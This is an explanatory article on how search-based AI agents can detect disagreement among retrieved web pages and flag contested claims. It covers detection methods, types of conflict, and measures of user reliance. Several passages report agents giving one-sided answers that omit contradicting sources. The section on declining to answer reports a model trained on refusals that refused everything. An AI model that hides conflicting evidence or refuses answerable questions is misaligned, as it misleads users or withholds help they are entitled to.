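# How AI agents can flag contested sources so that users can decide how much to check

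## What flagging a contested source means and what it should achieve

Search-based AI agents answer questions by searching the web and writing a reply with links to some of the pages they found. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity work this way when they search, and their "deep research" modes search many times before writing a long report. The pages often disagree. An agent can then write an answer that follows some of the pages and leaves out the rest, or it can add a flag. A flag is any visible sign that a claim is contested or uncertain, such as a label, a number, a highlight or a sentence. It should help the user decide which claims to check more closely.

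### How an agent gets from a question to an answer

The agent turns the user's question into one or more search queries. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the agent fetches text from some of them, which is called retrieval. Software then puts the question and the retrieved text into a single prompt, and a large language model writes an answer with citations that link statements to pages. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of such systems, describes this sequence. A deep research agent repeats it in a loop that *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) summarizes as plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesize.

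Users see only the final answer and any sources it cites, and the number of sources varies a lot between engines. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about US home internet to three engines every day for 90 days. A small ChatGPT model cited an average of 2.0 pages per answer and a small Gemini model cited 10.1, while Perplexity's model cited nothing in 96% of its answers. The engines also wrote new search queries for every answer, so answers to the same question could draw on different pages from one day to the next.

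### Fasting and diabetes

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts 458 search queries by the kind of disagreement in their results. For the query "Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes?", it prints three retrieved passages. The first mentions a few small human studies in which fasting led to weight loss and lower insulin needs in both type 1 and type 2 diabetes. The second advises people with diabetes against fasting. The third describes intermittent fasting as an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes.

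Here are two invented answers that an agent could write from those passages.

| Smooth answer | Answer with a flag |
|---|---|
| Yes. Intermittent fasting helps people with diabetes lose weight and reduces the insulin they need. It is an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes. | Sources disagree. Small studies found weight loss and lower insulin needs, and one page calls fasting an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes. Another page advises people with diabetes not to fast. |

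Every sentence of the smooth answer could carry a working link, and a user who clicked the links would find support for it. But the answer omits the second passage, which someone with diabetes would presumably want to know about before skipping meals. Real systems have given answers like this. In September 2025, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (*ConflictScore*, 2026) asked Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated. It said yes without mentioning exceptions such as severe allergies, although two of the documents it had retrieved contradicted the claim that everyone should.

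Liu and colleagues also give a usable definition of a contested claim. They split an answer into single claims and label each retrieved document as supporting a claim, contradicting it, or irrelevant to it. If at least one document supports the claim and at least one other contradicts it, there is a source conflict and the claim is contested. For example, "Fasting is beneficial for people with diabetes" is contested because two passages support it and one contradicts it. Older scores for factual accuracy count a claim as supported if any document backs it, so an answer that stated this claim without mentioning the conflict would get full marks.

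The definition is deliberately crude. It covers any conflict, whether the opposing page is a clinical guideline or an old blog post, and it doesn't settle whether the pages answer the same question. Part of the fasting dispute might disappear on a closer reading, because the third passage concerns only type 2 diabetes.

### Where the disagreement disappears

A disagreement between sources can drop out of an agent's answer at any step, starting with the wording of the question. A user who asks why fasting is good for diabetes has already assumed that it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) compared neutral health questions with versions that presupposed either the established answer or a wrong one. Models gave the established answer most often when the question presupposed it and least often when the question presupposed a wrong one.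 This order was the same across models and datasets.

A user's wrong guess can also keep opposing pages out of an agent's search results. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on 1,000 fictional worlds, each a set of 19 to 29 very short documents with one known right answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer at the start, the share of trials in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol found any document against it fell by 55.5 and 41 percentage points, respectively. Both models' accuracy fell by more than 40 points. Most of the other models found opposing documents about as often as they did without the suggestion, but several of them still lost accuracy.

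An agent may never open the page that has the right answer, or it may open the page and still adopt a wrong one. In another set of trials, Xiao and Yu placed a document for the wrong answer first in the results, with one for the right answer on the same results page. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 opened the right-answer document in only 58 of 200 trials. It never adopted the wrong answer in those 58, but did so in 43% of the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the document in 193 of 200 trials and still adopted the wrong answer in 69% of them. The documents ran to about 17 words and the agents had only three tool calls, so these rates probably don't carry over to ordinary web search. The distinction still matters, because making an agent read more would help with the first fault but might do nothing for the second. The second fault also occurs in longer tasks. In *DRNOISE* (2026), a test of deep research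 agents, a single plausible false document often led agents to abandon answers they had previously got right, sometimes after they had retrieved decisive evidence against it.

An agent can also leave out one side of a debate when it writes its answer. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put debate questions to several systems and counted an answer as one-sided if it left out either statements supporting the position in the question or statements opposing it. They found that 54.7% of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode and 94.8% of those from Microsoft's Copilot were one-sided. Both figures describe 2025 systems.

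Even correct answers can fail to mention that their sources conflict. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) audited 256 real answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had passed a correctness check. In 32 of them (12.5%), the retrieved pages conflicted and the answer gave no sign of it. The true share is probably higher, because the audit stopped at the first fault in each answer, and 112 answers failed for missing, single or duplicated support before they could be checked for conflict. Among the 144 answers that were checked for conflict, the share was 22%.

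Citations don't reliably show users every page an agent read. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of roughly 14,000 conversations with search-enabled models, which found a substantial gap between the pages the systems had apparently visited and the pages they cited. A user who opens every link still won't find a page that the agent read but didn't cite.

### Conflict between sources and doubt about the answer

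Some flags show a confidence level, which is the stated chance, in words or numbers, that an answer or claim is correct. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If an agent is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it marks 80% are right. Discrimination is how well a signal, or a person, separates right answers from wrong ones. An agent can have one without the other. For example, if it marks every answer 80% and gets 80% of them right, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence levels don't help the user choose which answers to check. A common measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence level than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The agent that always marks 80% has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance.

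Low confidence is probably a poor stand-in for source conflict, because a model can become more confident when it is given sources that disagree. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) gave six fairly small language models 920 yes/no health questions, along with a web document that supported the right answer, one that contradicted it, or both. When a model had the right document and the researchers added the contradicting one, average confidence dropped by only 5 or 6 percentage points, depending on the order of the documents. When a model had the wrong document and the researchers placed the right one before it, four of the six models became more confident, even though their sources now conflicted. Confidence often tracked whichever document had the most influence on the answer.

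The models' confidence could also be unreliable when there was no source conflict. When the prompt contained only the wrong document, the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was 46 percentage points, compared with 6 when it contained only the right one. An agent will therefore miss many source conflicts if it flags only its own low confidence, and flagging only source conflicts will miss cases where every page it found is wrong. A conflict can also be harmless. If one page is out of date, the agent may have good reason to be confident in the newer one.

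### Four outcomes and a formula

Any flag works by influencing what the user does. It may prompt checking, which means any step a user takes to test an answer, such as opening a cited page or searching independently. The user then follows the AI's answer or overrides it. Since the answer is either right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
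| The user follows it | Right decision | Overreliance |
| The user overrides it | Underreliance | Error caught |

Reliance is appropriate in the top left and bottom right cells. All four cells describe behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, which is something people do, from trust. A programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole has overrelied on it, even if they are sceptical about AI.

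If the task has only two options, such as yes and no, the outcomes combine into a short formula. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *x* the rate at which people follow right advice, and *y* the rate at which they override wrong advice. The AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and people get those right when they follow. It is wrong in the remaining 1 − *a*, and people get those right when they override, because only one other option is left. So:

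final accuracy = *a*·*x* + (1 − *a*)·*y*

With three or more options the second term would be too generous, since someone can reject a wrong answer and pick another wrong one.

In an invented example, an AI answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. Without a flag, people follow 90% of the right answers (72 questions) and override 30% of the wrong ones (6 questions). They end up with 78 right, slightly fewer than if they had copied the AI every time. The table compares this result with the results under three invented flags.

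| | *x* | *y* | Final accuracy | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 90% | 30% | 78% | 86% |
| Flag that helps people spot errors | 90% | 60% | 84% | 80% |
| Flag that makes people wary of everything | 75% | 45% | 69% | 71% |
| Flag that makes people accept more of everything | 95% | 15% | 79% | 93% |

A good flag raises *y*, the share of wrong answers that users reject, without lowering *x*, the share of right answers that they accept. Keeping *x* high matters more as the AI improves. When the AI is right 80% of the time, each percentage point lost on *x* cancels four points gained on *y*; at 95% accuracy, it cancels nineteen. A flag that appears on too many good answers can therefore cause more mistakes than it prevents. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they may not be. Someone who takes insulin might gladly reject several pieces of sound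 advice about fasting to avoid following one dangerous piece.

In the last row of the table, final accuracy rises by a point, but people catch half as many errors as before. Accuracy rises because they agree more often with an AI that is usually right, much as people did in a used-car pricing experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). This flag would look like a modest success if a study reported only final accuracy, so studies need to report *x* and *y* separately.

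### Why more trust or more agreement is not success

How often users agree with the AI is an even weaker guide to whether a flag works than final accuracy. In the table, the useful flag lowers agreement from 86% to 80%, while the flag that halves the number of caught errors raises it to 93%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time. Their final accuracy can range from 33.3%, if they override only right answers, to 100%, if they override only wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the losses caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from those caused by failing to tell when to follow it.

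Trust ratings are an even less direct measure, since they record how people feel about a system as a whole. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and concluded that impressions such as trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. A user may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it but use it anyway because they are short of time.

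In the same review, 13 of the 22 studies reported overreliance, but only 8 reported underreliance. Researchers who measure only overreliance would conclude that the flag that makes people wary of everything works, because *y* rises from 30% to 45%, and would miss the nine-point fall in final accuracy.

*x* and *y* must be measured carefully. A person who already knew the answer and agrees with the AI counts as following right advice, even though the advice changed nothing. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people for their own answer first, then showed them the AI's answer and let them revise. The formula also needs an agreed right answer, which the fasting question as worded may not have. An experimenter could instead score a narrower claim, such as that all three retrieved passages recommend fasting for people with diabetes. That claim is false,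 and a user could discover this by opening the second page.

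## Finding where the sources disagree

An agent could compare each claim in its draft answer with each page it retrieved, and so find the page that advises against fasting before the user has to. ConflictScore, the method that the definition of a contested claim comes from, does this in three steps. A language model does the first two, and the third is counting.

### Splitting, labelling and counting

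The model first splits the answer into claims, each a single statement of fact or opinion. It then checks one claim against one document at a time, picking out the most relevant snippet, giving a brief reason and labeling the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. Under Liu and colleagues' rules for this step, a document contradicts a claim if it contains anything incompatible with it, even without an explicit denial. In their example, a page that lists Frédéric Chopin among Polish scientists contradicts the claim that he was a famous musician. A document that mentions the topic but gives no grounds for judging the claim is irrelevant. Software then counts the labels to find the contested claims.

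A document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it, so a carefully worded claim is less likely to be contested. For example, "Fasting is beneficial for people with diabetes" is contested, while "Fasting helps some people with diabetes, but others should avoid it" probably isn't, because each of the three passages supports some part of it.

The table applies the method to the smooth answer about fasting, using invented labels. The ratio is the number of contradicting documents divided by the total number of supporting and contradicting documents.

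| Claim | Passage on small studies | Passage advising against fasting | Passage on type 2 treatment | Contested? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting is beneficial for people with diabetes | supports | contradicts | supports | yes | 1/3 |
| Fasting helps people with diabetes lose weight | supports | irrelevant | irrelevant | no | 0 |
| Fasting reduces the insulin they need | supports | irrelevant | irrelevant | no | 0 |
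| Intermittent fasting is an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes | irrelevant | contradicts | supports | yes | 1/2 |

ConflictScore turns these labels into two measures, and lower is better for both:

share of claims in conflict = 2/4 = 0.50

average ratio = (1/3 + 0 + 0 + 1/2) / 4 ≈ 0.21

FActScore, a widely used factuality score from 2023, would give the same answer a perfect 1.0. It checks each claim against all the documents together, and each of the four claims has at least one supporting passage, so the passage that advises against fasting has no effect on the score.

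Some of the labels are judgement calls. Lower insulin needs arguably support the last claim in part, and if the model labelled it that way, the claim's ratio would fall to 1/3 and the average to 0.17, but the share of claims in conflict would stay at 0.50. The ratio can also be high when the sources don't disagree, because a claim that every relevant page contradicts gets a ratio of 1 even though the pages agree that it is wrong. The yes/no column is therefore the better guide to where to put a flag.

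### Results on ConflictBench

Liu and colleagues assembled ConflictBench from five existing datasets to test the labelling step. Each of its 2,293 items pairs a single claim with a set of documents, and 1,280 of the items contain a conflict. Many of the conflicts were made by rewriting a document so that it gives a false answer. Others come from documents about different people or places with the same name. Only one dataset, ConflictingQA, consists of real web pages that disagree about contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design.

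With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labelling model, the method found 90% of the conflicts (recall), and 98% of its flags were right (precision). It left 97.7% of the conflict-free items unflagged. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well overall.

Liu and colleagues then read 50 of the errors, about a third of the total. In 28 of them, the benchmark's reference label was wrong, sometimes because it was out of date. Six were reasoning errors by the model, and five were mix-ups between people or things with similar names. The true error rate may therefore be lower than reported. But the review covered only cases where the model and the reference label disagreed, so it couldn't find cases where both were wrong.

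The other 11 errors came from pages that contradict themselves. One article reports research suggesting that cats can read human emotions, quotes experts who doubt it, and concludes that there is no evidence that cats can read our thoughts or emotions. The reference label for the claim that cats understand human emotions was "supports", but the model chose "contradicts". Neither label describes the article well. Since the method allows only one label per document, it can't record a dispute within a single page, and many good articles about contested topics contain such disputes.

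### How many flags would be right in use

The 98% precision depends on the benchmark's mix, in which 56% of items contain a conflict. If conflicts are rarer in real answers, there are more uncontested claims to flag by mistake, and a larger share of flags will be wrong. Let *p* be the share of claims that are truly contested, *r* the recall and *f* the share of uncontested claims that get a flag anyway. Then:

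share of flags that are right = *p*·*r* / (*p*·*r* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

On ConflictBench, *r* is 0.901 and *f* is 0.023. If an agent with these rates checks 10,000 claims and 25% of them are contested, it flags about 2,252 of the 2,500 contested claims and 170 of the 7,500 others, so 93% of its flags are right. If only 5% are contested, it flags about 450 contested claims and 216 others, so 68% of its flags are right.

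Both prevalences are assumptions. The best evidence for the higher one comes from *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran 1,510 unambiguous factual questions through Google and asked annotators whether the top ten results gave more than one answer. Annotators found more than one answer for about 25% of the questions. The rate was about 20% for "who" questions and almost 40% for "how" questions. Each question had only one annotator, and when one of the researchers rechecked 50 of them, agreement on whether there was a conflict was moderate (a kappa of 0.615, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). In the benchmark that includes the fasting question, Cattan and colleagues put 65% of queries in a conflict category, but they chose the queries for the purpose and counted pages that merely complement each other as conflicting.

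These rates are per question, but agents flag individual claims. A question counts as contested even if only one page in ten dissents, and most claims in a long answer are probably uncontroversial, so the rate per claim could be well below 25%.

The rate of false flags is just as uncertain. In four of the five datasets, which supply 934 of the 1,013 conflict-free items, the researchers added two random documents written for other questions to one supporting document. Random documents are easy to recognize as irrelevant, but real search results are all roughly on topic, and the 79 conflict-free items with real web pages were much harder. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrongly flagged 13 of them (16%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 23 (29%). The table shows how the share of flags that are correct changes with these rates.

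| Source of the error rates | 25% of claims contested | 5% of claims contested |
|---|---|---|
| All of ConflictBench, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93% | 68% |
| Real web pages only, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65% | 23% |
| Real web pages only, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 15% |

The lower rows are rough estimates because they cover only 79 items, but they are the closest match to what a search agent does. Based on them, between a third and most of the agent's flags could be false. Longer answers are also more likely to contain a false flag. If an answer contains 20 uncontested claims and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 37% at the benchmark's overall rate and 97% at Gemini's rate on real pages. Users who see many false flags may stop checking any flags.

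### Asking for balance, and feeding the conflicts back

Detecting disagreement would matter less if a model could follow an instruction to be balanced. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 contested questions and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. The plain prompt didn't mention disagreement. A "balanced" prompt told the model to hedge and consider all perspectives, and a more detailed prompt also told it to attribute information and avoid definite claims unless the sources agreed. The table gives the average share of claims in conflict.

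| Model | Plain | Balanced | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

The prompts barely changed the scores, but this may be partly because of how the scores are measured. For example, the flagged answer about fasting says that one page describes it as an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes. Once the model has separated that sentence from the rest of the answer, the page advising against fasting may seem to contradict it, so an answer that presents the dispute fairly can score as badly as one that hides it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues suspect that this happened with the detailed prompt. An agent that uses the method to place flags therefore also needs to check whether its answer already mentions the dispute.

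Telling a model about the specific conflicts in its answer seems to help more. In another test, models used ten Google results to answer two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. When ConflictScore found a conflict, the model was given the details and answered again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers in this group and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1 mini corrected 16 of 43 wrong answers and changed 8 of 207 right ones to wrong. The test didn't include a second attempt without the conflict details, so part of the gain may come from answering again. In one case, a model correctly answered that only the import and sale of chewing gum are illegal in Singapore, then changed its answer because several official-looking pages stated that chewing it was illegal too.

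### Other detectors

ConflictScore is slow because it requires a separate judgement for each claim against each document, so a 20-claim answer based on ten documents needs 200 judgements. Claude Haiku 4.5 took about six hours to process ConflictBench, or almost ten seconds per item, and each item had only one claim. Putting all the documents into one prompt is faster, but models then tend to merge or overlook contradictory details.

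*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares retrieved documents in pairs, so five documents require ten comparisons. A small classifier handles 73% of the pairs, and a language model handles the rest, where the classifier's confidence is below 0.7. This costs 62% less than using the language model for every pair, but accuracy drops from 95.1% to 90.8%. On a test set with conflicts planted by GPT-4o, precision was 92.1% and recall was 85.6%. Performance was lower on questions with naturally occurring ambiguity, and conflicts of opinion were the hardest type to classify.

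Comparing documents with each other can find disputes that the answer leaves out, which is a clear advantage over starting from the answer. For example, if the retrieved pages disagreed about whether fasting causes dangerously low blood sugar, and the answer never mentioned blood sugar, ConflictScore would have no claim to test, but a pairwise detector could still find the dispute.

A detector can also produce a degree of uncertainty instead of a yes or no. In Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), *EVIDENTIALRAG*, a small model reads each passage and divides a total weight of 1 between the possible answers and "don't know". Suppose it puts 0.8 on answer A for one passage, 0.8 on answer B for another, and the remaining 0.2 on "don't know" for each. The weight in direct conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the weight on "don't know" for both is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The system counts 60% of the conflict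 as uncertainty, which gives 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 ≈ 0.42. It answers directly below 0.35, describes the disagreement from 0.35 to 0.65, as it would here, and declines to give a definite answer above 0.65. If both passages had supported A, the uncertainty would have been 0.04. On a set of questions with unreliable or contradictory evidence, the system acknowledged 51.2% of conflicts, compared with 12.1% for ordinary retrieval. However, it treats every passage as equally reliable.

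If the documents form a fixed collection, such as a company's PDFs, checking for contradictions can start before retrieval. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system that compares each new passage with similar ones already in the collection, and the user resolves any contradiction before the passage is added. The system checks again at retrieval and shows warnings beside the answer. An agent searching the open web can only check at retrieval.

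### Copied pages that look like independent sources

All these methods count documents, but ten pages may repeat the same piece of reporting. In the audit of Tencent's Yuanbao assistant, Zhao and colleagues tried to trace each cited page to the origin of its evidence. They found that 85 of the 256 answers (33%) cited several pages, enough to pass a test that only checks for citations, but those pages did not have at least two independent origins.

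Copying is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. They call this a lower bound because their sample left out many originals and reprints. Of the 150 matched pairs they examined, 52 were agency stories, 40 were articles shared between titles with the same owner, 22 were syndicated, 8 reproduced a press release and 1 was a republished article. The other 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages.

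Copies can badly distort the ratio, but they have little effect on the yes/no test for a contested claim, which needs only one document on each side. If six more websites reprinted the passage that recommends fasting for type 2 diabetes, the first claim in the table would have eight supporting documents and one contradicting, and its ratio would fall from 1/3 to 1/9. A sentence such as "most sources agree" would be just as misleading. If the reprints filled the first page of results, the opposing document might no longer appear there, and the yes/no test would miss the conflict too.

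Language models can make the same mistake. Metales and colleagues showed models false claims about invented people, supported by either one news report or three identical reprints under different outlet names. With three reprints instead of one report, acceptance rose from 21% to 90% for Microsoft's phi4 and from 6% to 71% for a small Llama model. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% of the claims after one report, and the rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant. These are older models, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested discount exact repetitions. Pages that reword a shared source are harder to discount because they don't look like repetitions.

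How an agent divides up its evidence can affect the answer. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small models the same 160 words from a single document, either as one record or as four. Splitting the text raised the models' preference for the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. An agent that cuts a long page into several chunks may therefore give that page extra weight.

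The obvious remedy is to group copies and count each group once. When Metales and colleagues did this in a simulated news stream, the share of copied false claims that four models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of true claims they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points. But copies can be hard to find. Text matching caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 rewrites that three language models produced. A test based on names, dates and figures caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, since a rewrite usually keeps them. It caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had reworked from an agency story or press release, because journalists tend to add details of their own. Liu, Zhou and Wang prove more generally that if the same visible text could have come from either shared or separate origins, no method that reads only the text can always tell which.

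Warning the model about copies can also backfire. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the false claims when it saw a single report with no note. When it saw three reports with a note that they were reprints of one agency story, it accepted none of the false claims, but it also rejected the true ones. A plain count of independent origins may be more useful to users than a warning that makes a sound report look suspect.

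### Conflicts that retrieval never brought in

A detector can't flag a disagreement with a page that the agent didn't retrieve. A search can miss a page because the user's wording steered it elsewhere or because the page ranked too low. Such misses also make benchmarks hard to build. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, had to assemble 100 of their 736 test examples by hand because ordinary web searches didn't reliably find some kinds of conflict, such as a fact that has since changed.

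An agent can deliberately search for opposing claims. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) did this in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* to collect the web pages in ConflictingQA. They turned each yes/no question into two opposing statements, such as "aspartame is safe" and "aspartame is not safe", and searched for both. For the fasting question, a second search for "people with diabetes should not fast" would have a good chance of finding the missing advice.

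However, a search for the opposite view will find someone who holds it on almost any subject. ConflictScore treats every document equally, so one conspiracy website is enough for a well-established claim to count as contested. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues asked a model to rate the trustworthiness of the documents before its second attempt at the TruthfulQA questions, but accuracy rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%. An agent that searches for both sides will miss fewer real disputes, but it will also have to judge which of the disputes it finds belong in the answer.

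## Choosing an answer that fits the kind of disagreement

Whether a disagreement belongs in an answer depends largely on why the pages disagree. Two pages may give different numbers because one is three years older, in which case the agent can use the newer number. If the pages disagree because researchers disagree, the agent has no single right answer to give. Cattan and colleagues sort disagreements into types and match each type with the kind of answer a person would normally give.

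### Five types and the answers they call for

| Type | Example query | What the pages contain | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | One page gives 10 April 1912, another just April 1912 | A direct answer without hedging |
| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Bus lanes can make buses faster, but a US study found that driving gets people to work twice as fast | One combined answer that doesn't present the matter as a debate |
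| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Two passages in favour, one against | A neutral summary of each side |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | 35, 37 or 38, depending on the page's date | The latest figure, with an optional mention of older ones |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | One page gives the premiere, 4 April 2017, and another gives 30 May, the date of the last episode | The correct date, ignoring the inaccurate page |

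Cattan and colleagues distinguish complementary information from a real conflict by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with every page. For example, a person could agree that buses are faster in some cities and cars are faster in others, but not that people with diabetes shouldn't fast and also that fasting is an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes. If the warning against fasting covered only people who take insulin, the two claims about diabetes might be compatible too. The agent should then explain who can fast instead of reporting a dispute.

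A single rule such as "always present both sides" gives bad answers to most of these queries. Cattan and colleagues quote an answer about the number of visitors to the International Space Station that gives 258 from one page and over 260 from another, as if this were a difference of opinion, when the count had gone up. A better answer gives the latest figure in the results, 279 as of March 2024, and presents the others as older. Another answer keeps both *Prison Break* dates by stating that the season premiered on 4 April and "was released" on 30 May, which makes the error look like extra detail.

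The opposite rule, "always give the single best answer", would turn the fasting question into a yes or a no. Cattan and colleagues' benchmark, CONFLICTS, has 458 queries. Presenting both sides suits the 115 with conflicting opinions (25%), and a single answer suits 228 (50%). Neither rule suits the other 115, which have complementary information.

### How well people and models identify the type

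Cattan and colleagues took the queries from existing datasets and collected an average of 9.2 Google results for each. Google's short snippets often left out the context that explained a disagreement. For "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years, but the full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history. The researchers therefore extracted the most relevant passage of up to 512 tokens (a few hundred words) from each full page.

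Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled each query independently and discussed their disagreements, and a third expert reviewed the result. As optional hints, the annotators saw answers that Gemini 1.5 Pro had written, one from each page. The final labels were no conflict for 161 queries, complementary information for 115, conflicting opinions for 115, outdated information for 62 and misinformation for only 5. The researchers think misinformation was rare because search engines rank unreliable pages lower.

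Models were much less reliable at this task. When given the definitions and examples, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, named the right type for 65.3% of queries, and GPT-4o did so for 59.2%. Always guessing "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

Even so, naming the type of disagreement first helped models write suitable answers. The table shows the share of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking that fitted the type under three conditions. With the plain prompt, the model received only the query and the pages. In the two-step method, it named the type and then used that label to write an answer. In the third condition, the researchers gave it the experts' label.

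| Type | Plain prompt | Two-step method | Given the right type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| All queries | 68.3% | 76.6% | 89.3% |

Almost all of the two-step method's gain came from questions with conflicting opinions, where the plain prompt often produced a single viewpoint or a summary that strongly favoured one. On questions without conflict, the score fell by 3.7 percentage points. That is only about six answers, so it may be chance, but it could matter if most of an agent's questions are uncontested. Let *q* be the share of questions with conflicting opinions, and suppose that the rest have no conflict. Then:

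change in the share of suitable answers = 37.1*q* − 3.7(1 − *q*) percentage points

This is zero when *q* is about 9%. Below that, the method would do more harm than good, assuming every unsuitable answer counts the same. An agent could avoid some of the harm by naming the type only when a detector has already found a conflict.

A model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also graded the answers. It agreed with human judgements on 89% of a sample of 100, so small differences in the table mean little.

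These are mid-2025 models, and today's best may do considerably better. Mishra and colleagues, in *From Evidence to Judgment*, applied the same five types to their 736 newer examples, but they tested only four open models from 2023 and 2024. Before further training, 66% to 81% of the models' answers fitted the type of disagreement when the models were given a detailed prompt. After they trained the models to judge each page and name the type before answering, the range was 78% to 82%. Telling the trained models the right type added only 1.3 percentage points on average.

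Grading may be part of the difficulty. When Mishra and colleagues' reviewers screened the benchmark examples, they agreed closely on the type (a kappa of 0.92) but less on whether an answer suited its type (0.67). The AI judges' agreement with the reviewers was only 0.41. A low score on this measure can therefore reflect a disputed judgement as well as a bad answer.

### When to give no answer

When the retrieved pages don't support any answer, the agent should say so, but disagreement alone isn't a reason to refuse. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to tell these cases apart. For each training question, they prepared one set of pages that supported the right answer, a second that added misleading pages, and a third that contained only the misleading pages. They taught the model to answer whenever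 the supporting pages were present and to reply "Insufficient information" when they were missing.

On new questions, the trained model declined every time the supporting pages were missing, while a version trained only to answer never declined. Both correctly answered 66% of the questions that did have supporting pages. Training on refusals alone produced a model that refused everything, so the training data must also include questions the model should answer.

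Each of these questions had one known right answer. The fasting question doesn't, and its three passages contain plenty of relevant information, so "insufficient information" would be a poor reply.

### What developers ask of their models

The 27 October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, gives different instructions for different kinds of question, along lines similar to the five types (OpenAI, 2025). On factual questions, the model should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give context without taking a stance, but it should clearly say that slavery and genocide are wrong. If a topic has several perspectives, it should describe the significant ones and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential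 support".

OpenAI also rules out false neutrality. Asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should just say yes.

These rules would exclude the smooth answer about fasting, but they leave the weighing of sources largely to the model. A view can be widely accepted with little evidence behind it, and the rule about attention doesn't specify whether acceptance or evidence should count for more. The model should favour "reliable sources", but the rule includes no test of reliability, so it doesn't settle how much space a general warning should get next to a few small studies.

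OpenAI's rule of thumb is that the model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. Higher stakes call for more explicit warnings. By default, the model should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "If my sources are correct" and avoid percentages. OpenAI's list of causes of uncertainty includes outdated information, unclear instructions and gaps in the model's knowledge, but not disagreement between sources.

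OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer

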